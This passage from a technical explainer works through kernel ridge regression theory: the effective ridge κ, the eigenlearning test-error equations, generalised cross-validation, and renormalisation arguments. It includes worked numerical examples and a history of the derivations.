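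The term δ/κ is the part of the n units of learnability that goes to the ridge. Simon and colleagues interpret it by treating the ridge as a tail of small eigenvalues. They add δ/M to each of M eigenvalues, where M is huge. Each addition has a learnability of about δ/(Mκ), so together they account for δ/κ. An explicit ridge is thus the limiting case of a tail with infinitely many modes that the model never learns. The reverse construction also works. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) describes a kernel with an extra amount δ′ added only when its two inputs coincide. Ridgeless regression with this kernel fits every label exactly, yet at new inputs it gives the same predictions as ordinary ridge regression with ridge δ′.

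Other researchers derived the equation before the conservation law appeared. According to *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024), Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan first computed the test error of kernel regression with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data.

Multiplying the equation by κ turns it into an expression for the effective ridge. Since 1 − L_i = κ/(λ_i + κ), the product κL_i equals λ_i(1 − L_i), and so

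nκ = δ + Σ_i λ_i (1 − L_i)

Each mode adds to nκ its eigenvalue times the share of the mode left unlearned. A mode far below the threshold adds nearly its whole eigenvalue, as in the tail sum. A mode far above the threshold adds about κ, however large its eigenvalue is, because the unlearned share shrinks as the eigenvalue grows. The identity also shows that nκ lies between δ and δ plus the sum of all the eigenvalues. It doesn't give κ directly, because the L_i depend on κ, but it includes every mode, so there is no need to choose where to cut the spectrum.

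A cut still gives useful bounds. Replace the first ℓ terms of the sum by 1, and λ_i/(λ_i + κ) by the larger λ_i/κ in all the others. For any ℓ below n, this gives

nκ ≤ (δ + Σ_{i>ℓ} λ_i) · n/(n − ℓ)

The bound is the explicit ridge plus the tail sum, with a correction for the ℓ examples that the strong modes have used up.

### The worked example

The invented kernel of the previous section has 10 modes of eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 of eigenvalue 0.001, with n = 100 and δ = 0. The equation becomes

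10/(1 + κ) + 10/(0.001 + κ) = 100

and its solution is κ ≈ 0.109, so the effective ridge is about 10.9. The strong modes have learnability 0.90 and the weak ones 0.009. Although the model recovers almost nothing of any single weak mode, the 10,000 of them account for 91 of the 100 units of learnability. In the sum for the ridge, the weak modes contribute 9.9 and the strong modes 1.0, because the model leaves a tenth of each strong mode unlearned. The plain tail sum of 10 is therefore slightly low. The bound with ℓ = 10 gives 11.1.

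If we delete the weak modes and set δ = 10, the equation becomes 10/(1 + κ) + 10/κ = 100, which gives κ ≈ 0.110. The strong modes again have learnability 0.90, and the ridge term 10/κ contributes the 91 units that the weak modes contributed before.

The short tail of 100 modes with eigenvalue 0.1 also sums to 10, but it gives a very different result from the tail of 10,000 modes.

| | Long tail, δ = 0 | No tail, δ = 10 | Short tail, δ = 0 |
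|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.011 |
| Effective ridge nκ | 10.9 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Learnability of strong modes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Learnability of weak modes | 0.009 | – | 0.90 |

The kernel has only 110 modes, so 100 examples are nearly enough to determine them all, and little remains unlearned to act as a ridge. The tail sum overstates the effective ridge by a factor of nine.

One can also test the equation at n = 1, where there is least reason to expect it to work. For the kernel on the circle with eigenvalues 1 and 1/k², the exact calculation for one example gave 23% recovery of the slow wave. The equation gives κ ≈ 3.59 and a recovery of 22%.

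### Measuring κ from the data

Solving the equation requires the kernel's eigenvalues over the whole input distribution, which are hard to estimate. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) computed eigenvalues from samples of various sizes, using kernels derived from pretrained image networks. The estimates converged slowly as the sample grew, and the trend at one sample size could be a misleading guide to the true spectrum.

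The trace formula avoids this, because it needs only the n-by-n matrix that the regression inverts anyway. At zero ridge the trace of K_n⁻¹ is Σ_j 1/μ_j, so

nκ = n / Σ_j (1/μ_j)

This is the harmonic mean of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues. In the long-tail example, about 90 of them lie near 10 and about 10 are of order 100. The large ones add very little to the sum of inverses, so the harmonic mean is close to 11. In the short-tail example, some eigenvalues are close to zero. The smallest terms dominate a harmonic mean, so it falls to about 1.

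Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, prove versions of both the learnability formula and the trace formula for Gaussian observations with a positive ridge. They call κ the signal capture threshold. In the notation used here, their bound on the error of the learnability formula grows with the ratio of Σλ_i to δ. The bound is therefore tight only when the explicit ridge is much larger than the sum of the eigenvalues, and the unlearned modes then add almost nothing to the ridge. At δ = 0, the ridgeless case, the bound is infinite. Later work by Misiakiewicz and Saeed, on which *Learning between the peaks* builds, proves that the components of the test error concentrate around deterministic values, under assumptions that treat low-order and high-order modes separately.

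Nobody can test the formulas directly on real data, because the true distribution is unknown. Wei and colleagues instead checked whether the trace formula and the learnability formula were consistent with each other on their network kernels, by comparing measurable quantities that the two formulas together predict. They report that the formulas agreed. This is weaker than a direct test, since both formulas could be wrong and still agree.

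### Power-law spectra

The cut was least satisfactory for eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−α), and for these the equation can be solved almost completely. At zero ridge it reads Σ_i 1/(1 + κ i^α) = n. Mallinar and colleagues replace the sum by an integral, trap the true value between two such integrals, and find that for large n

κ ≈ [(π/α)/sin(π/α)]^α · n^(−α)

For α = 2 the constant is π²/4, or about 2.47, so the threshold is about 2.47 times the nth eigenvalue and the effective ridge is about 2.47/n. The eigenvalues beyond mode n sum to about 1/n, which underestimates the effective ridge by a factor of about 2.5.

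Learnability falls gradually with rank, from 0.98 at mode n/10 to 0.62 at n/2, 0.29 at n and 0.09 at 2n. By the identity for nκ, the modes beyond n contribute 0.89/n to the ridge, a little less than their full sum, because the model partly learns them. The modes up to n contribute 1.58/n, which the tail sum leaves out entirely. Most of the effective ridge therefore comes from modes that the regression has partly or largely learned. Starting the tail sum at mode 0.4n would give the right total, but only because omitting the earlier modes would offset counting the later ones in full.

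The size of the discrepancy depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall:

| Exponent α | κ divided by λ_n | Effective ridge divided by tail sum beyond n |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The tail sum is a better guide when the spectrum falls slowly, because more of the ridge then comes from modes that the model barely learns. For α = 1.1, about 62% of the ridge comes from modes ranked beyond 10n, compared with 4% for α = 2. Slow decay is realistic for images. In several two-class image problems, Simon and colleagues estimated exponents near 1 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and slightly larger ones for MNIST. With such a spectrum, much of the ridge comes from modes ranked too low to estimate individually, which is a practical reason to measure κ by the trace.

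An explicit ridge also interacts with a power-law spectrum in a way that the rule "add the tail sum to δ" misses. Let κ_0 be the threshold at zero ridge. Simon and colleagues extend the calculation to a positive ridge, which gives

1 = (κ_0/κ)^(1/α) + δ/(nκ)

When α = 2 and δ equals nκ_0, the ridge that the spectrum provides by itself, the total ridge is 2.6 times nκ_0, whereas simple addition would give 2 times. The penalty δ leaves more of each mode unlearned, and the newly unlearned parts add to the ridge. In the long-tail example, the same choice of δ gives 2.1 times nκ_0, because nearly all of the weak modes' weight is already unlearned when δ = 0.

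### An explicit formula from physics

The equation defines κ only implicitly. A computer solves it easily, but Simon and colleagues also found an explicit formula by noticing that the same mathematics describes a free Fermi gas, a standard model in physics. The particles in this gas do not interact, and each orbital holds at most one of them. If orbital i has energy −ln λ_i and the gas has chemical potential −ln κ, then orbital i is occupied with probability λ_i/(λ_i + κ), which is the learnability of mode i. The n training examples correspond to n particles, and the conservation law corresponds to the number of particles being fixed.

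Physicists can calculate the occupation probabilities by letting the number of particles fluctuate around an average of n, which leads to the implicit equation. They can also hold the number at exactly n. For this second calculation, give every set of n different modes a weight equal to the product of its eigenvalues, and let m_n be the sum of the weights over all such sets. At zero ridge the result is

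κ ≈ m_n/m_(n−1)

The learnability of a mode is then approximately the share of the total weight on sets that contain that mode. With one example, this share is λ_i/Σ_j λ_j, which is the exact learnability for the circle.

The two calculations agree for large n. Suppose each mode is included independently with probability λ_i/(λ_i + κ). If κ = m_n/m_(n−1), then n − 1 and n are the two most likely numbers of included modes, and they are equally likely. A standard result on sums of independent yes-or-no draws then places the average number between n − 1 and n, whereas the implicit equation sets it to exactly n. The explicit formula's κ therefore lies between the implicit equation's values for n − 1 and n examples. For λ_i = i^(−2), the explicit formula gives κ = π²/(2n(2n + 1)), and the implicit equation gives π²/(2n + 1)² almost exactly. The two values differ by 5% at n = 10 and by 0.5% at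 n = 100.

In a Fermi gas, the occupation probability is always the same S-shaped function of energy, and the chemical potential changes only its position. Likewise, the curve of learnability against ln λ_i should have the same shape for every kernel and data distribution, and should shift towards smaller eigenvalues as n grows. Simon and colleagues measured learnabilities on three artificial domains with 8 and 64 examples, for both kernel regression and trained networks. Once they divided each eigenvalue by the predicted κ, all the points fell on a single curve.

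## What test error do the eigenlearning equations predict?

The coefficient that the regression assigns to mode i averages L_i v_i over training sets of size n, where L_i is the mode's learnability and v_i is the target's coefficient. The coefficients vary between training sets, so the test error depends on their variance as well as on the difference between their averages and the target's coefficients. Simon and colleagues show that the variance also follows from the learnabilities, and they call the resulting formulas the eigenlearning equations.

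### The equations

Solving the equation for κ gives every L_i. From these one computes the overfitting coefficient

E_0 = n / (n − Σ_i L_i²)

and then the test error, averaged over training sets:

test error = E_0 · (Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + ε²)

In the brackets, (1 − L_i) v_i is the part of the target's coefficient that the average prediction misses, and ε² is the variance of the label noise. E_0 multiplies both. If the target is zero and the noise variance is 1, the formula reduces to E_0, so E_0 is the test error after training on pure noise. No method can get below 1 on that task, so E_0 − 1 is the extra error from fitting the noise. It grows without limit as Σ_i L_i² approaches n, which happens when nearly all the learnability is in n modes.

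E_0 is also the derivative of the effective ridge nκ with respect to δ, so a small explicit ridge δ raises the effective ridge by E_0 δ.

Statisticians split test error into bias, the error of the average prediction, and variance, the error due to scatter around that average. Here the bracket is the bias (Simon and colleagues count the label noise in it), and the rest is the variance:

variance = (1 − 1/E_0) · test error

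The target does not appear in E_0, so the kernel, the sample size and the ridge alone fix the share of the error that is variance. For the learned coefficients f̂_i, the equations give

average of f̂_i = L_i v_i

variance of f̂_i = L_i² · (test error) / n

with zero covariance between different coefficients. The scatter in one coefficient thus depends on the error of the whole fit. Even a well-learned mode scatters widely if the labels contain a lot that the regression cannot explain.

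### The worked example at n = 100

This example again uses the invented kernel with 10 strong and 10,000 weak modes and no explicit ridge. The target has mean square 1, divided in any way among the strong modes, and the noise variance is 0.25. No method can get a test error below 0.25, and always predicting zero gives 1.25.

The squares of the learnabilities found earlier, 0.902 for each strong mode and 0.0091 for each weak one, sum to 8.13 + 0.83 = 8.96, so E_0 = 100/(100 − 8.96) ≈ 1.098. The average prediction misses (1 − 0.902)² ≈ 0.0096 of the target's power. Adding the noise variance of 0.25 gives 0.2596, and multiplying by E_0 gives a test error of about 0.285.

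| Method | E_0 | Target power missed on average | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the 10 strong modes only | 1.11 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Strong modes only, δ = 10 | 1.09 | 0.0098 | 0.283 |
| Strong modes and long tail, δ = 0 | 1.10 | 0.0096 | 0.285 |
| Strong modes and short tail, δ = 0 | 11.1 | 0.0001 | 2.77 |

Ordinary least squares on only the ten modes that matter, if they were known in advance, would reach a test error of 0.278. Ridgeless regression with the long tail fits all 100 noisy labels exactly, and its test error is only 0.007 higher. With the short tail, it also fits every label, but its test error is more than twice that of always predicting zero.

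The long-tail error exceeds the minimum of 0.25 by 0.035, of which 0.010 is missed signal and 0.026 is variance. By the variance formula, the ten strong coefficients account for 0.023 of the variance and the 10,000 weak ones for only 0.0024, less than 1% of the test error. The 0.0024 is the error that the narrow spikes add by carrying the fit through each label. The earlier estimate put the spikes' mean square at 1% of the mean squared difference between the strong part of the fit and the labels. That difference is 0.23 for regression on the strong modes with δ = 10, so the estimate gives about 0.0023, close to the formula's value.

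### How the variance follows from the mean

Simon and colleagues get the variance without any new approximation, by differentiating the average with respect to the eigenvalues. Set the ridge and the noise to zero for the moment. As before, let u_j be the column of values that mode j takes at the training inputs, and define

Z_ij = u_iᵀ K_n⁻¹ u_j

If the labels are the values of mode j alone, the learned coefficient along mode i is λ_i Z_ij. For i = j this is the learnability, so Z_ii averages 1/(λ_i + κ). For i ≠ j, Z_ij averages zero because, under Gaussian universality, flipping the sign of every value of mode j gives an equally likely training set and flips the sign of Z_ij.

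In any particular training set, though, mode j does leak into coefficient i. The size of the leak comes from asking how Z_ii changes when λ_j increases. The kernel matrix contains λ_j u_j u_jᵀ, so the rule for differentiating an inverse gives

∂Z_ii/∂λ_j = −Z_ij²

exactly, for every training set. Now average both sides. The average of Z_ii depends on λ_j only through κ, and therefore

average of Z_ij² = (∂κ/∂λ_j) / (λ_i + κ)²

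Differentiating the equation Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ) = n gives the remaining piece:

∂κ/∂λ_j = (1 − L_j)² / (n − Σ_k L_k²)

Multiplying by λ_i² v_j² turns this into the mean square of the leak from the target's mode j into coefficient i:

L_i² (1 − L_j)² v_j² / (n − Σ_k L_k²)

The part of mode j that the regression fails to learn leaks into the modes that it learns well. Summing over j gives the variance in mode i, L_i² · (test error)/n. Summing that over i and adding the bias gives the test error formula. Simon and colleagues then restore the ridge by treating it as a tail of very many tiny eigenvalues, as they did for κ.

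The step is less safe for i = j, the effect of a mode on its own coefficient. Jacot and colleagues count the mode's own term (1 − L_i)² v_i² twice in the variance of f̂_i. Simon and colleagues count it once and regard the extra term as an error, because without it the variances add up to the correct total. This is a weak test, since the extra term is only a small part of the total. A kernel with M equal eigenvalues gives a stronger test. Under the same Gaussian assumption, ridgeless regression with this kernel projects the target onto a random n-dimensional subspace of an M-dimensional space, and the variance has an exact formula. For a target made of one mode, the variance is 2c(1 − c)/(M + 2), with c = n/M, which agrees with Jacot's formula and is about twice the value from Simon's. With this kernel, the coefficients of two modes that each make up much of the target are also slightly correlated.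 None of this matters for the test error when n is large.

The mean and variance together predict other properties of the learned function, such as its smoothness. On the circle, the average squared slope of the prediction is Σ k² L_i² (v_i² + (test error)/n), where k is the frequency of mode i. Simon and colleagues checked the corresponding formula on spheres of increasing dimension, using a polynomial kernel and linear targets, and found a good match, especially for large n and high dimension. In these experiments, high dimension by itself did not make the learned functions much steeper than their targets, contrary to the common belief that it does and so makes them easy to fool with tiny changes to the input.

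### Why unlearned signal counts as noise

The derivation left out label noise, which Simon and colleagues add as a mode with eigenvalue zero and coefficient ε. The kernel cannot represent that mode, so its learnability is 0 and it adds ε² to the bracket. The mode adds ε φ(x_j) to the label of each training input x_j. Under Gaussian universality, these terms are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance ε², just like label noise. At a new input, the mode shifts the label by an amount the regression cannot predict, as fresh noise does.

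The same reasoning applies almost unchanged to a mode with a small positive eigenvalue. If half of the target's power in the worked example sits in the weak modes instead of the strong ones, the test error rises from 0.285 to 0.82. Replacing that half with random label noise of the same variance, 0.5, gives 0.83. The weak half is a fixed function, but 100 examples are too few to distinguish it from noise. The two differ only as n grows, because more data can make a weak mode learnable.

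Sollich's *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* (2001) described the contribution of modes not yet learned as "effective noise". Canatar and colleagues find the same for inputs spread evenly in all directions. The unlearned tail of the kernel's spectrum adds to the ridge, and the part of the target in those modes adds to the noise.

### Estimating the test error from the training data

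Applying the formula requires the target's coefficients, which nobody has in practice. Its link to the training error removes that need. Define the training error as the mean of (y_j − f̂(x_j))², measured against the noisy labels. Then

training error = (δ/(nκ))² · test error

The ratio of training error to test error does not depend on the target. In the table's second row, δ = 10 and nκ = 10.99, so the training error is 0.83 × 0.283 ≈ 0.234.

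One can see why by leaving out one example at a time. Write A = K_n + δI. The residual at training example j is

y_j − f̂(x_j) = δ (A⁻¹y)_j

Now train on the other n − 1 examples, and let r_j be the amount by which the resulting function misses y_j. Suppose we change label j to the value that this function predicts, y_j − r_j, and put the example back. The function already fits the new example perfectly, so including it changes nothing, and the residual at j is zero. With e_j for the column that has 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, this means that (A⁻¹(y − r_j e_j))_j = 0, and so

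r_j = (A⁻¹y)_j / (A⁻¹)_jj

Each training residual is therefore δ (A⁻¹)_jj times the corresponding left-out residual. The diagonal entries of A⁻¹ average trace(A⁻¹)/n, which equals 1/(nκ) by the trace formula. If they are all close to that average, every training residual is approximately the left-out residual times δ/(nκ), the share of the effective ridge that comes from the explicit ridge. Left-out residuals are errors on unseen examples, so their mean square estimates the test error.

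At δ = 0 the relation between the two errors becomes 0 = 0. But the left-out residuals do not contain δ as a factor, and putting the average diagonal entry into their formula gives

test error ≈ n · yᵀA⁻²y / (trace A⁻¹)²

This estimate needs only the kernel matrix and the labels, and it still works when the model fits every label exactly. Statisticians know it as generalised cross-validation, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) traces to Craven and Wahba in 1978 and Golub and colleagues in 1979. Jacot and colleagues rediscovered it in 2020 as the Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator, or KARE.

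They tested KARE with three kernels on two classification problems, treated as regression with labels +1 and −1. The problems were telling 7 from 9 in 2,000 MNIST images and classifying 1,000 examples from the Higgs dataset in particle physics. Over a range of kernel widths and ridges, the estimate closely followed the error on 1,000 other examples. With only 100 or 500 MNIST images, it was still right on average. They also used KARE on 200 images to choose the ridge and the kernel width. Both KARE and fourfold cross-validation found the settings with the lowest test error, whereas the likelihood, a standard Bayesian criterion, favoured ridges that were too large. Unlike cross-validation, KARE does not require retraining the model for each split of the data.

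The proof covers a much narrower range of cases than the experiments. The bounds on the learnability and test error formulas are both useful only for a large explicit ridge, and the test error bound needs a ridge √n times larger.

The kernel matrix also yields E_0. Differentiating the trace formula for κ with respect to δ gives

E_0 ≈ n · trace(A⁻²) / (trace A⁻¹)²

If μ_1, …, μ_n are the eigenvalues of K_n, this is the mean square of the numbers 1/(μ_j + δ) divided by the square of their mean. It equals 1 when all the μ_j are equal and grows as they become more uneven. A few eigenvalues close to zero, such as those from the short tail, dominate the mean square and make E_0 large. The ratio does not depend on the labels, so one can measure how badly a kernel overfits noise on a set of inputs before collecting any.

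### Who derived the formula

The oldest approach uses Gaussian processes, the Bayesian counterpart of kernel ridge regression, in which δ is the assumed noise variance and every prediction comes with an error bar. In *Learning Curves for Gaussian Processes*, Sollich (1998) wrote the average error in terms of the kernel's eigenvalues and derived several approximations from that expression. Most work of that period assumed that the model matched the process that generated the data. Sollich's 2001 paper dropped this assumption by letting a "teacher" process generate the data and giving the "student" model a different noise level and a different kernel with the same eigenmodes.

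The calculation adds one training example at a time and tracks a matrix that determines the error bars. The average change per example is a ratio that nobody can average exactly, so Sollich averaged the numerator and denominator separately and treated n as continuous. This gives a differential equation, whose solution contains κ through the relation

nκ = δ + (average squared error bar at a new input)

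The part of the effective ridge that is not added explicitly is thus the uncertainty in the Gaussian process's predictions. The leave-one-out argument leads to the same interpretation, because 1/(A⁻¹)_jj is exactly δ plus the squared error bar at x_j computed from the other examples. If the target is a random draw from the process that the kernel describes, and δ equals the noise variance, the error bars are correct on average. Setting v_i² to its average value λ_i in the eigenlearning formula then gives a test error of exactly nκ, as Jacot and colleagues also report. Sollich found by a separate calculation that the 2001 approximation becomes exact for certain inputs as their dimension grows, and it agreed well with simulations that used only ten input dimensions.

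Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan rederived the formula in 2020 and connected it to the neural tangent kernel. They used the replica method, which treats the regression objective as the energy of a physical system and the training set as random impurities frozen into it. The error follows from the average, over training sets, of the logarithm of a sum over all possible functions. Because a logarithm is hard to average, the method averages the mth power of the sum, which describes m copies of the system that share a training set, and then lets m go to zero. Physicists trust this limit from experience, but it has no general proof.

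Jacot and colleagues used random matrix theory, adapting their earlier work on random feature models, and obtained error bounds for finite n. Simon and colleagues then replaced most of the random matrix theory with the conservation law and the derivatives above. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan give an even shorter derivation in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), using free probability, a theory of sums and products of large random matrices. They treat the covariance matrix of the training sample as the true one multiplied by random noise. Averaging over the noise multiplies the ridge by a factor called the S-transform, which is nκ/δ in the notation used here. The test error is the training error times the square of this factor. They find analogous relations for random feature models.

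Meanwhile, statisticians including Dobriban and Wager, and Hastie and colleagues, derived equivalent formulas for linear ridge regression. Simon and colleagues remark that the two groups worked largely unaware of each other. The statisticians prove their results for features that are Gaussian or nearly so, whereas most of the kernel papers assume Gaussian features as an approximation and justify it by experiment.

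| Here | Sollich (2001) | Canatar and colleagues | Jacot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit ridge δ | σ², the student's noise variance | λ | Nλ |
| effective ridge nκ | σ² plus the average squared error bar | κ | Nϑ |
| overfitting coefficient E_0 | no separate symbol | 1/(1 − γ) | ∂ϑ/∂λ |
| noise variance ε² | the teacher's noise variance | σ² | ε² |
| test error includes label noise | no | no | yes |

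The symbol σ² stands for the ridge in Sollich's paper and for the label noise in Canatar's. Both papers leave out the label noise, so they would give 0.035 for the worked example instead of 0.285.

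## How does the renormalisation argument of Cohen, Malka and Ringel reach the same ridge?

Renormalisation is a technique from physics that averages over a system's finest details and keeps their combined effect as a change in the remaining parameters. For example, an engineer calculating the flow of water through a pipe uses a single number, the viscosity, to represent the effect of molecular collisions instead of following individual molecules.

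In kernel regression the unlearned modes are the fine details, and the ridge is the parameter that changes. The Gaussian-process view, in which δ is the assumed variance of the label noise, makes this easy to see. There the target is a random function whose coefficient along mode i has variance λ_i. Split the function into a strong part g and a weak part h. A label is then

y_j = g(x_j) + h(x_j) + noise

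If we model only g, we can treat h(x_j) as a random number whose variance is the sum of λ_i φ_i(x_j)² over the weak modes. If its values at different training inputs are nearly uncorrelated, h acts like extra noise in the labels. Leaving it out therefore raises the ridge by about the tail sum, the same increase as when we replaced K_weak with a multiple of the identity.

Cohen and colleagues first posted their version of this argument in 2019. They wanted learning curves for infinitely wide networks. Their method starts from the formula for plentiful data and adds corrections in powers of 1/n. That expansion needs a sizeable ridge, but regression with the NTK has none, so they replaced part of the kernel with a ridge before expanding.

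### Trading high powers for a ridge

Suppose that every input has length 1. The NTK of a fully connected network then depends only on the inner product x·x' and has a power series with non-negative coefficients b_q:

K(x, x') = Σ_q b_q (x·x')^q

The renormalised NTK at scale r, written K^(r), keeps the powers up to r and drops the rest. The dropped coefficients add up to

σ_r² = Σ_{q>r} b_q

The claim is that ridgeless regression with the full kernel gives nearly the same predictions as regression with K^(r) and a ridge of σ_r².

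Cutting the power series at r = 1 gives the straight-line approximation of Liang and Rakhlin, with σ_r² as their γ. Replacing the dropped powers with a ridge works for the same reason in both arguments, because those powers add σ_r² to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing to the similarities between different inputs. Keeping more powers makes this off-diagonal remainder smaller still, because two random inputs in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d, and its qth power is of order d^(−q/2). With d = 50, a typical inner product is 0.14, and its fourth power has a root mean square of 0.0037.

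Cutting the power series differs slightly from cutting the list of modes. The fourth power of x·x' contains polynomials of degree 0 and 2 as well as 4, so dropping it slightly lowers the eigenvalues of modes that remain. But one can cut the power series without knowing the modes of the data.

The neglected off-diagonal entries form an n-by-n matrix with entries of order d^(−(r+1)/2). Its typical eigenvalues are larger by a factor of √n, so the mean squared gap between the two predictions should grow like

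n / d^(r+1)

until the predictions are so accurate that more data hardly changes them. Keeping one more power of x·x' reduces the gap by a factor of d. This is a scaling argument, not a proof, and the constants are not small. At d = 50 the typical fourth power is about nine times larger than d^(−2).

The cutoff r must be large enough for the exchange to be accurate but small enough to leave a sizeable ridge for the expansion. Both requirements can be met when the coefficients b_q fall slowly, because their tail is then still substantial beyond r.

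Cohen and colleagues checked the exchange by running both regressions on the same training sets. The predictions agreed closely for r as small as 3 or 4, for synthetic inputs on a sphere and for CIFAR-10 photographs rescaled to unit length. The photographs matter because the theory does not guarantee that they behave like random points on a sphere. This check only compares the two regressions with each other. Predicting the error on photographs would also require the kernel's eigenvalues for that data, which the team did not have.

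### The test in 50 dimensions

For a full prediction they took inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 50 dimensions and the NTK of a ReLU network of depth 4. They chose r = 3, which gives σ_r² = 0.018. The truncated kernel has only the polynomials of degree 0 to 3 as modes. With n = 1,000 and a ridge of 0.018, the threshold between learned and unlearned modes is 0.018/1,000 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. (The paper prints 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is a slip.)

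| Degree | Number of modes | Eigenvalue | Learnability, ridge 0.018 | Learnability, full equation for κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50 | 7.27 × 10⁻³ | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 1,274 | 5.98 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 22,050 | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 0.005 |

A thousand examples are therefore enough for the model to learn the linear part of a target, but it learns about a quarter or less of the quadratic part and almost none of the cubic part. If the ridge stayed at 0.018, the quadratic modes would reach a learnability of one half at about 3,000 examples and the cubic modes at about 110,000.

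The last two columns differ because σ_r² is only part of the effective ridge. The modes kept in the truncated kernel are not fully learned either, and their unlearned shares add to the ridge. Solving the equation for κ with δ = 0.018 gives an effective ridge of 0.029.

The correction that Cohen and colleagues calculate goes part of the way. They derive it with the replica method and Feynman diagrams, a bookkeeping device for long expansions, and for inputs on a sphere it lowers the learnability of mode i by

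(1/n) · λ_i C / (λ_i + σ_r²/n)², where C = Σ_j λ_j (1 − L_j)

The L_j are the learnabilities at ridge σ_r². The correction is the first-order effect of raising the ridge from σ_r² to σ_r² + C. C is the same sum that appears in nκ = δ + Σ λ_i(1 − L_i), so applying the correction amounts to one step of solving that equation by repeated substitution.

The step is large here because, at n = 1,000, C is about 0.010, more than half of σ_r². Cohen and colleagues expected their expansion to hold for n well above 50, but they based that estimate on only the 51 constant and linear modes, and the quadratic and cubic modes contribute nine-tenths of C. The one-step correction is therefore slightly too large and gives a quadratic learnability of 0.14, compared with 0.17 from the full equation.

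The error is less sensitive to this. For one of their targets, with half its mean square in linear modes and half in quadratic ones, the plentiful-data formula with ridge 0.018 gives an error of 0.28 at n = 1,000, the corrected version 0.37, and the eigenlearning equations 0.38. Cohen and colleagues compared their curves with the average error of exact kernel regression over about ten training sets at each sample size, and report excellent agreement. Agreement was also good for |w·x|, where w is a random direction. No polynomial equals this function on the sphere. They trained no networks for this test and relied on the proven equivalence between very wide networks and the NTK.

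### Choosing initial weights by formula

A second experiment did involve networks, each with one hidden layer of 16,384 ReLU units. They learned a target with equal power in degrees 1, 2 and 3 from 1,000 points on a sphere in 10 dimensions. Cohen and colleagues varied the spread of the random starting weights and of the biases in each of the two layers. These four numbers change the NTK's eigenvalues and hence the error that the theory predicts. They chose the values within 50% of the customary ones that minimised the predicted error, and trained a network with them. For comparison, they trained one network with the customary values and 21 with random values from the same range.

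| Starting values | Network's test loss | Predicted loss | Average loss of kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 21 random | 0.413 | 0.406 | 0.382 |
| Median of 21 random | 0.313 | 0.316 | 0.319 |
| Customary | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.317 |
| Best of 21 random | 0.175 | 0.198 | 0.214 |
| Optimised by formula | 0.078 | 0.110 | 0.141 |

The optimised network had a quarter of the usual loss and less than half the loss of the best random network. The optimisation took about 30 seconds, while training one network took about 2.5 hours on a 20-core processor.

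The formula ranks the settings in this table correctly, but it underestimates the loss where the loss is low. It predicts 0.110 for the optimised setting, whereas the kernel regression it describes averages 0.141 over training sets. The method also requires knowing how much of the target's power lies in each polynomial degree, which was given here. Both weight scales ended up at the lower limit of the permitted range, so the true optimum probably lies outside it. Cohen and colleagues set that limit because smaller starting weights make gradients vanish and training very slow.

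### Removing modes one shell at a time

The power-series cut removes everything above degree r in one go. In work with J. N. Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, remove the modes gradually, as the physicist Kenneth Wilson did for other systems. They start with the explicit ridge δ and every mode in place, and average over a thin shell of modes with the smallest eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues in the shell sum to much less than the current ridge ρ, and if the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables, the shell's only effect on the average prediction is

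ρ → ρ + (sum of the eigenvalues removed)

They then repeat the step with the next shell. The natural place to stop is the first learnable mode, whose eigenvalue is about ρ/n. The ridge is then δ plus the eigenvalues of all the modes removed.

In the long-tail example, removing all 10,000 weak modes of eigenvalue 0.001 gives ρ = 10 and, at n = 100, a threshold of 0.1. The weak modes lie far below the threshold and the strong ones far above it, so the stopping point is consistent. The weighted sum gives 10.9 instead of 10.

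For the short tail, with 100 modes of eigenvalue 0.1 in place of the 10,000, the procedure has no consistent stopping point. Removing all 100 also gives ρ = 10 and a threshold of 0.1, but this equals the eigenvalue of the removed modes, so they were not unlearnable. Stopping earlier lowers the threshold further. The failure is a useful sign that the plain tail sum of 10 is wrong here, where it is nine times too large.

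If the ridge is exactly zero, the first step is formally unjustified, because no eigenvalue is small compared with zero. This matters little when the tail is long. After 100 of the 10,000 weak modes have been integrated out, the ridge is already 100 times the next eigenvalue, and those 100 steps have supplied only 1% of the final ridge.

The procedure counts each eigenvalue either in full or not at all, while nκ weights each one by its unlearned share, so the two differ for modes near the threshold. The review *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* points out that the procedure can be combined with the equation for κ. One can stop the removal early, while every removed mode is clearly unlearnable, and then use the resulting ρ as the explicit ridge in the equation for the remaining modes. This gives the same final ridge, and replacing the weak modes of the long-tail example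 with a ridge of 10 very nearly did too.

The review also tracks the target's coefficient v_k in each removed mode, which Jefferson and colleagues set to zero because it does not affect the average prediction. Removing mode k adds λ_k to the ridge and v_k² to the label-noise variance term in the equations. The gradual procedure therefore also reproduces the eigenlearning result that unlearned signal acts as noise.

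### Power-law spectra and the learning curve

Jefferson and colleagues use their procedure to estimate how fast the error falls when λ_i = i^(−α) and the target's squared coefficients v_i² fall at the same rate. With a fixed explicit ridge δ, the threshold in the plentiful-data formula is the mode k where k^(−α) = δ/n. The number of learned modes then grows like n^(1/α), and the error from the unlearned modes falls like n^(−(α−1)/α).

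Without an explicit ridge, the calculation changes because the ridge depends on how many modes remain. Removing all modes beyond k gives

ρ ≈ k^(−(α−1)) / (α − 1)

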